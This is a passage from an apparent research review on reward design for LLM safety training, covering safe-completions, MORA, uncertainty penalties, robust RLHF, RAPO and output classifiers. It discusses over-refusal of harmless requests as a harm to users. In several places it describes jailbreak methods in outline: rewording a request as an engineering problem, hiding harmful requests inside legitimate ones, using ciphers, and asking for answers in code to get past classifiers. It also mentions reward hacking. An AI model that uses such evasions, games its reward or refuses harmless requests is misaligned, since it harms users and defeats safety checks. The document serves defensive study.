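In the last row, a bare refusal gets a product of zero because it doesn't help, so even the jailbroken answer scores higher. A developer who multiplies the scores therefore has to give good refusals some credit for helpfulness.

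OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the answer fully follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline, minor one. Only an answer with a safety score of exactly 0 earns nothing however helpful it is. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. That credit for indirect help solves the problem of the bare refusal.

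The method, safe-completions, also changes what counts as a good answer. OpenAI previously trained models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. With safe-completions, a model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal with alternatives. In one example, two requests sought the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model refused the request that began "Tell me how to light" but fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the details and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead.

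That is close to a jailbreak by rewording, and it is a good reason to judge the answer as well as the request, since dangerous details are equally dangerous under either wording. A safety grader could still be fooled. In the illustration above, the jailbroken answer would win again if its safety score rose above about 0.44.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. The version trained with safe-completions gave safer answers to prompts with unclear intent. On malicious prompts, it was about as safe as the other version, and its helpfulness was more than a point higher on a four-point scale. They also found that GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious prompts, but those two models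 differ in many ways besides safety training.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, gave similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts, with three to five reviewers per prompt. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

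GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Pooled comparisons can't reward that kind of improvement directly because they don't record severity.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from multiplying. The controlled models differed in their example answers as well as their reward, and the refusal-trained model wasn't trained on a weighted sum. The prompts were also a sample of real use, not a set of jailbreaks. The results support the approach as a whole on ambiguous requests.

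### Requests that leave room for both

Some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness may come from the prompts. If a request asks only for something dangerous, no answer can score highly on both. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the root of the trade-off and that drawing more answers from the model can't remove it. In the paper's tests, more than 30% of the model's answers to safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 hardly changed the best achievable scores.

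MORA rewrites the prompts. It finds safety prompts that the model answers unhelpfully and uses a language model to blend each one with a request that has a legitimate purpose. The policy then answers several versions, and MORA keeps only those that produce both safe and unsafe answers. For DPO training, the chosen answer is the most helpful safe one.

This table shows results for a Llama 3 model. The safety column gives the share of harmless answers to AdvBench's harmful requests, and the helpfulness column gives the win rate on ordinary instructions. The two single-criterion models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 respectively. The models in the last four rows combine PKU-SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback, a different helpfulness dataset.

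| Preference training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, mixed in ordinary DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Both, with MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| Both, with MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| Both, with MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The existing methods MODPO and MO-ODPO treat helpfulness and safety as separate objectives within DPO. Both score higher on safety than ordinary mixing. MO-ODPO scores nearly 39 percentage points higher, while losing two points in helpfulness. This is fairly good evidence that the way developers combine objectives affects how often a trained policy complies with plain harmful requests.

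MORA's result is weaker evidence that the prompts are to blame. MORA also labels its pairs safety-first, and in a related experiment Huang and colleagues selected pairs in nearly the same way without rewriting the prompts. The resulting model gave harmless answers 99.5% of the time but had a win rate of only 54.4%. The pairing rule seems to produce most of the safety, while the rewritten prompts may explain MORA's greater helpfulness. Some of the difference could also come from the data, since the related experiment used HelpSteer2 instead of UltraFeedback.

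Like many jailbreaks, MORA's rewritten prompts hide a harmful request inside a legitimate one. These prompts might therefore make a model more resistant to such attacks, but AdvBench doesn't test this because its requests aren't disguised.

MORA's choice of rejected answers could limit its benefit. It rejects the *least* helpful unsafe answer to maximize the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The policy is therefore seldom trained on comparisons between a safe answer and a polished harmful one, which are the comparisons a jailbreak exploits.

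### Discounting doubtful scores

A jailbreak may also succeed because the reward model is guessing. A developer can allow for this by replacing the score with a cautious estimate,

$$r(x,y) - k\,u(x,y)$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the reward model is and $k$ sets how much that matters. Suppose a refusal scores 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a harmful answer to a strange prompt scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.6. At $k = 2$ the refusal wins by 0.3 to −0.2.

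*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating $u$. Two train several scoring layers or adapters on the same language model and measure how much their scores differ. A third switches off random parts of the network, and the fourth calculates uncertainty from the fit of a single final layer. None was consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the method, and larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were overconfident. The comparison measures the quality of the estimates but does not test whether a policy trained on them is safer.

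These methods measure uncertainty due to limited data, not disagreement. Suppose 60% of a very large set of labels favour a harmful answer over a refusal. Several reward models trained on those labels will all score the harmful answer higher, so $u$ will be small and the penalty will have little effect. The low-quantile score from distributional preference learning (DPL) is meant for that case. A penalty on $u$ is better suited to mismatched generalisation, where the prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

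A more elaborate method reduces the influence of doubtful scores during reinforcement learning. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer's score $r_i$ becomes an advantage, $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace this with

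$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{n,i}^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\sigma_{n,i}^2$ is the estimated noise variance of one answer's score, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. If $\sigma_s^2$ is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, while one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

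In their example, the user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a bloated answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the mean of the four answers to 9. The bloated answer gets an advantage of 1.66, and the good answer gets −0.15. The new formula shrinks the bloated answer's advantage almost to zero. However, it keeps the same mean, so the good answer still scores below the mean and training still makes that answer less likely. Dividing by $\sigma_s$, which is smaller than $\sigma$, can increase the penalty.

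The weight also shrinks uncertain penalties as much as uncertain rewards. If the reward model gives a jailbroken answer a low but uncertain score, training discourages that answer less. The cautious estimate above would instead lower the score further, which seems safer.

Pan and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicts ratings on the half of the test items where it is most confident. Its predictions explained 98.5% of the variance in PKU-SafeRLHF's severity ratings, compared with 95.5% for the best earlier method. They present the method as a remedy for reward hacking, but their experiments mostly test reward prediction, and they leave broader tests of trained policies to later work.

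### The price of caution

A low-quantile rule gives a lot of power to the most cautious annotators. Suppose 98 of 100 annotators value a full answer to an alarming but innocent question at 1 and the other two value it at −1, while everyone values a refusal at 0. The answer's average is 0.96, but its 0.01 quantile is −1, so the rule favours refusing. Any group larger than 1% could veto an answer, including a group that supplied false labels to make the model useless. A refusal could also have a low quantile, for example if a few annotators thought it very harmful to refuse a question about an overdose.

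Preparing for the worst case can also make a reward model less accurate. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to do well even if the mix of prompts changes. Their method minimises the highest loss that any nearby mix of the training data could produce:

$$\min_{r}\; \max_{D:\, d(D,D_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))\big]$$

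$D_0$ is the original mix, and $\rho$ is the share of the total weight that can move between comparisons. At each training step, the method moves weight to the comparisons that the reward model gets most wrong.

They trained reward models from Google's Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Ordinary training gave 81.0% accuracy on the safety tests. With $\rho = 0.2$, safety accuracy was 80.9%, and average accuracy over all the tests rose from 72.3% to 72.9%. Safety accuracy then fell to 71.2% at $\rho = 0.4$, 58.2% at 0.6 and 48.2% at 1.0, which is about the same as guessing. Robust training of the policy made little difference to safety accuracy, which was 38.5% to 41.2% compared with 40.0% for the standard method, though each figure comes from a single run.

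The method is meant to guard against unfamiliar prompts. It isn't designed for disagreement between annotators and can handle it badly. Suppose the dataset contains only the item from the start of the report, on which seven people chose A and three chose B. When the reward model favours A, the three labels for B have the higher loss, so the method moves weight to them. With $\rho = 0.1$ they get 40% of the weight, and the best score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With $\rho = 0.2$ they get half, and the gap disappears. In a real dataset the weight could go to other items, but mislabelled comparisons also tend to have high losses, so a large $\rho$ may give wrong labels more weight in training.

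Over-refusal is the most direct way these defences can hurt users, and an average helpfulness score can miss it. Huang and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary instructions, few of which merely sound dangerous. A model could keep its win rate on them while refusing to explain how to kill a computer process. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models had this problem with XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe.

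Safe-completions should cause less over-refusal, since a partial answer is often available and earns more reward than a refusal. The 620 biological prompts included harmless ones to test for over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on that set rose by about half a point on the four-point scale with no loss of safety.

### Defences that leave the feedback alone

Developers can also defend against jailbreaks without changing how they combine preferences. They can train a model on jailbreaks, have it reason about safety before answering, or place a separate filter around it.

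A better voting rule can't help with kinds of prompts that nobody has judged, such as requests hidden in a cipher, because there are no labels to combine. Adversarial training addresses this gap by adding such prompts to the training data. Training on Qi and colleagues' 256 examples of answers that turn into refusals greatly reduced the success of attacks that supply a harmful opening. But coverage is patchy, and models that Chang and colleagues trained on different safety examples failed on noticeably different jailbreaks.

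Training on more adversarial prompts won't help if the training target is wrong. For example, if the pooled score favours a full answer when a user claims to be a security researcher, reinforcement learning on more such prompts will make the policy comply more reliably. Correcting this requires changing the score or label.

Safety reasoning can help a model identify the intent behind a disguised request. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why this sometimes fails. They tested a small reasoning model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on jailbreaks at three levels of complexity and measured how much of its reasoning concerned safety.

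| Complexity of the prompt | Attack success rate | Safety share of reasoning when it refused | Safety share when the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| Medium | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% |
| High | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% |

They conclude that complex attacks require more safety reasoning. In a simplified mathematical model, they treat a prompt as an average of one harmful idea and $k$ innocent ones, and prove that the number of safety-related reasoning steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. This is plausible, because each innocent idea dilutes the harmful one. The measured shares of safety reasoning are weaker support than they seem, because a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to plan an answer. Safety will therefore take up more of its reasoning whether or not the extra reasoning caused the refusal.

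RAPO, a training method from Wei, Zhang and colleagues, makes the model begin with a paragraph about safety. An AI judge rewards the model if the detail in that paragraph suits the complexity of the prompt, and another reward covers the final answer. RAPO cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak prompts from 68.7% to 5.6% for a model distilled from DeepSeek, and they report that the model kept its general abilities.

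That is a much larger drop than DPL's best result on its test pairs, although the DPL test measured a reward model's scores, not a policy's answers. RAPO's training also includes jailbreak prompts, so the reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem of criteria. Its reward for the final answer favours refusals on prompts labelled harmful and useful answers on prompts labelled benign, so somebody must first label the prompts, and people often disagree about borderline requests.

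The approaches can also be combined. Safe-completions builds on an earlier OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about the written safety policy before it answers. The reasoning can help the model identify that an engineering question is really about explosives, and the reward determines how it should then respond.

Classifiers are separate models that check the user's prompt, the answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. An output classifier can stop a harmful answer whatever the cause, such as pooled labels, shallow refusals or an unfamiliar disguise. If a policy complied with 20% of jailbreaks and a classifier missed 5% of the resulting answers, 1% of jailbreaks would succeed, provided the two failures were independent. They often won't be, because an attacker can search for a prompt that defeats both the policy and the classifier, for instance by asking for the answer in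 code.

A classifier can't turn a harmful answer into a useful partial one, as safe-completions tries to do, and false alarms can add up even when they are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would stop 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. Someone also has to label the classifier's training examples and choose how cautious it should be, which raises the same disagreements about borderline requests.
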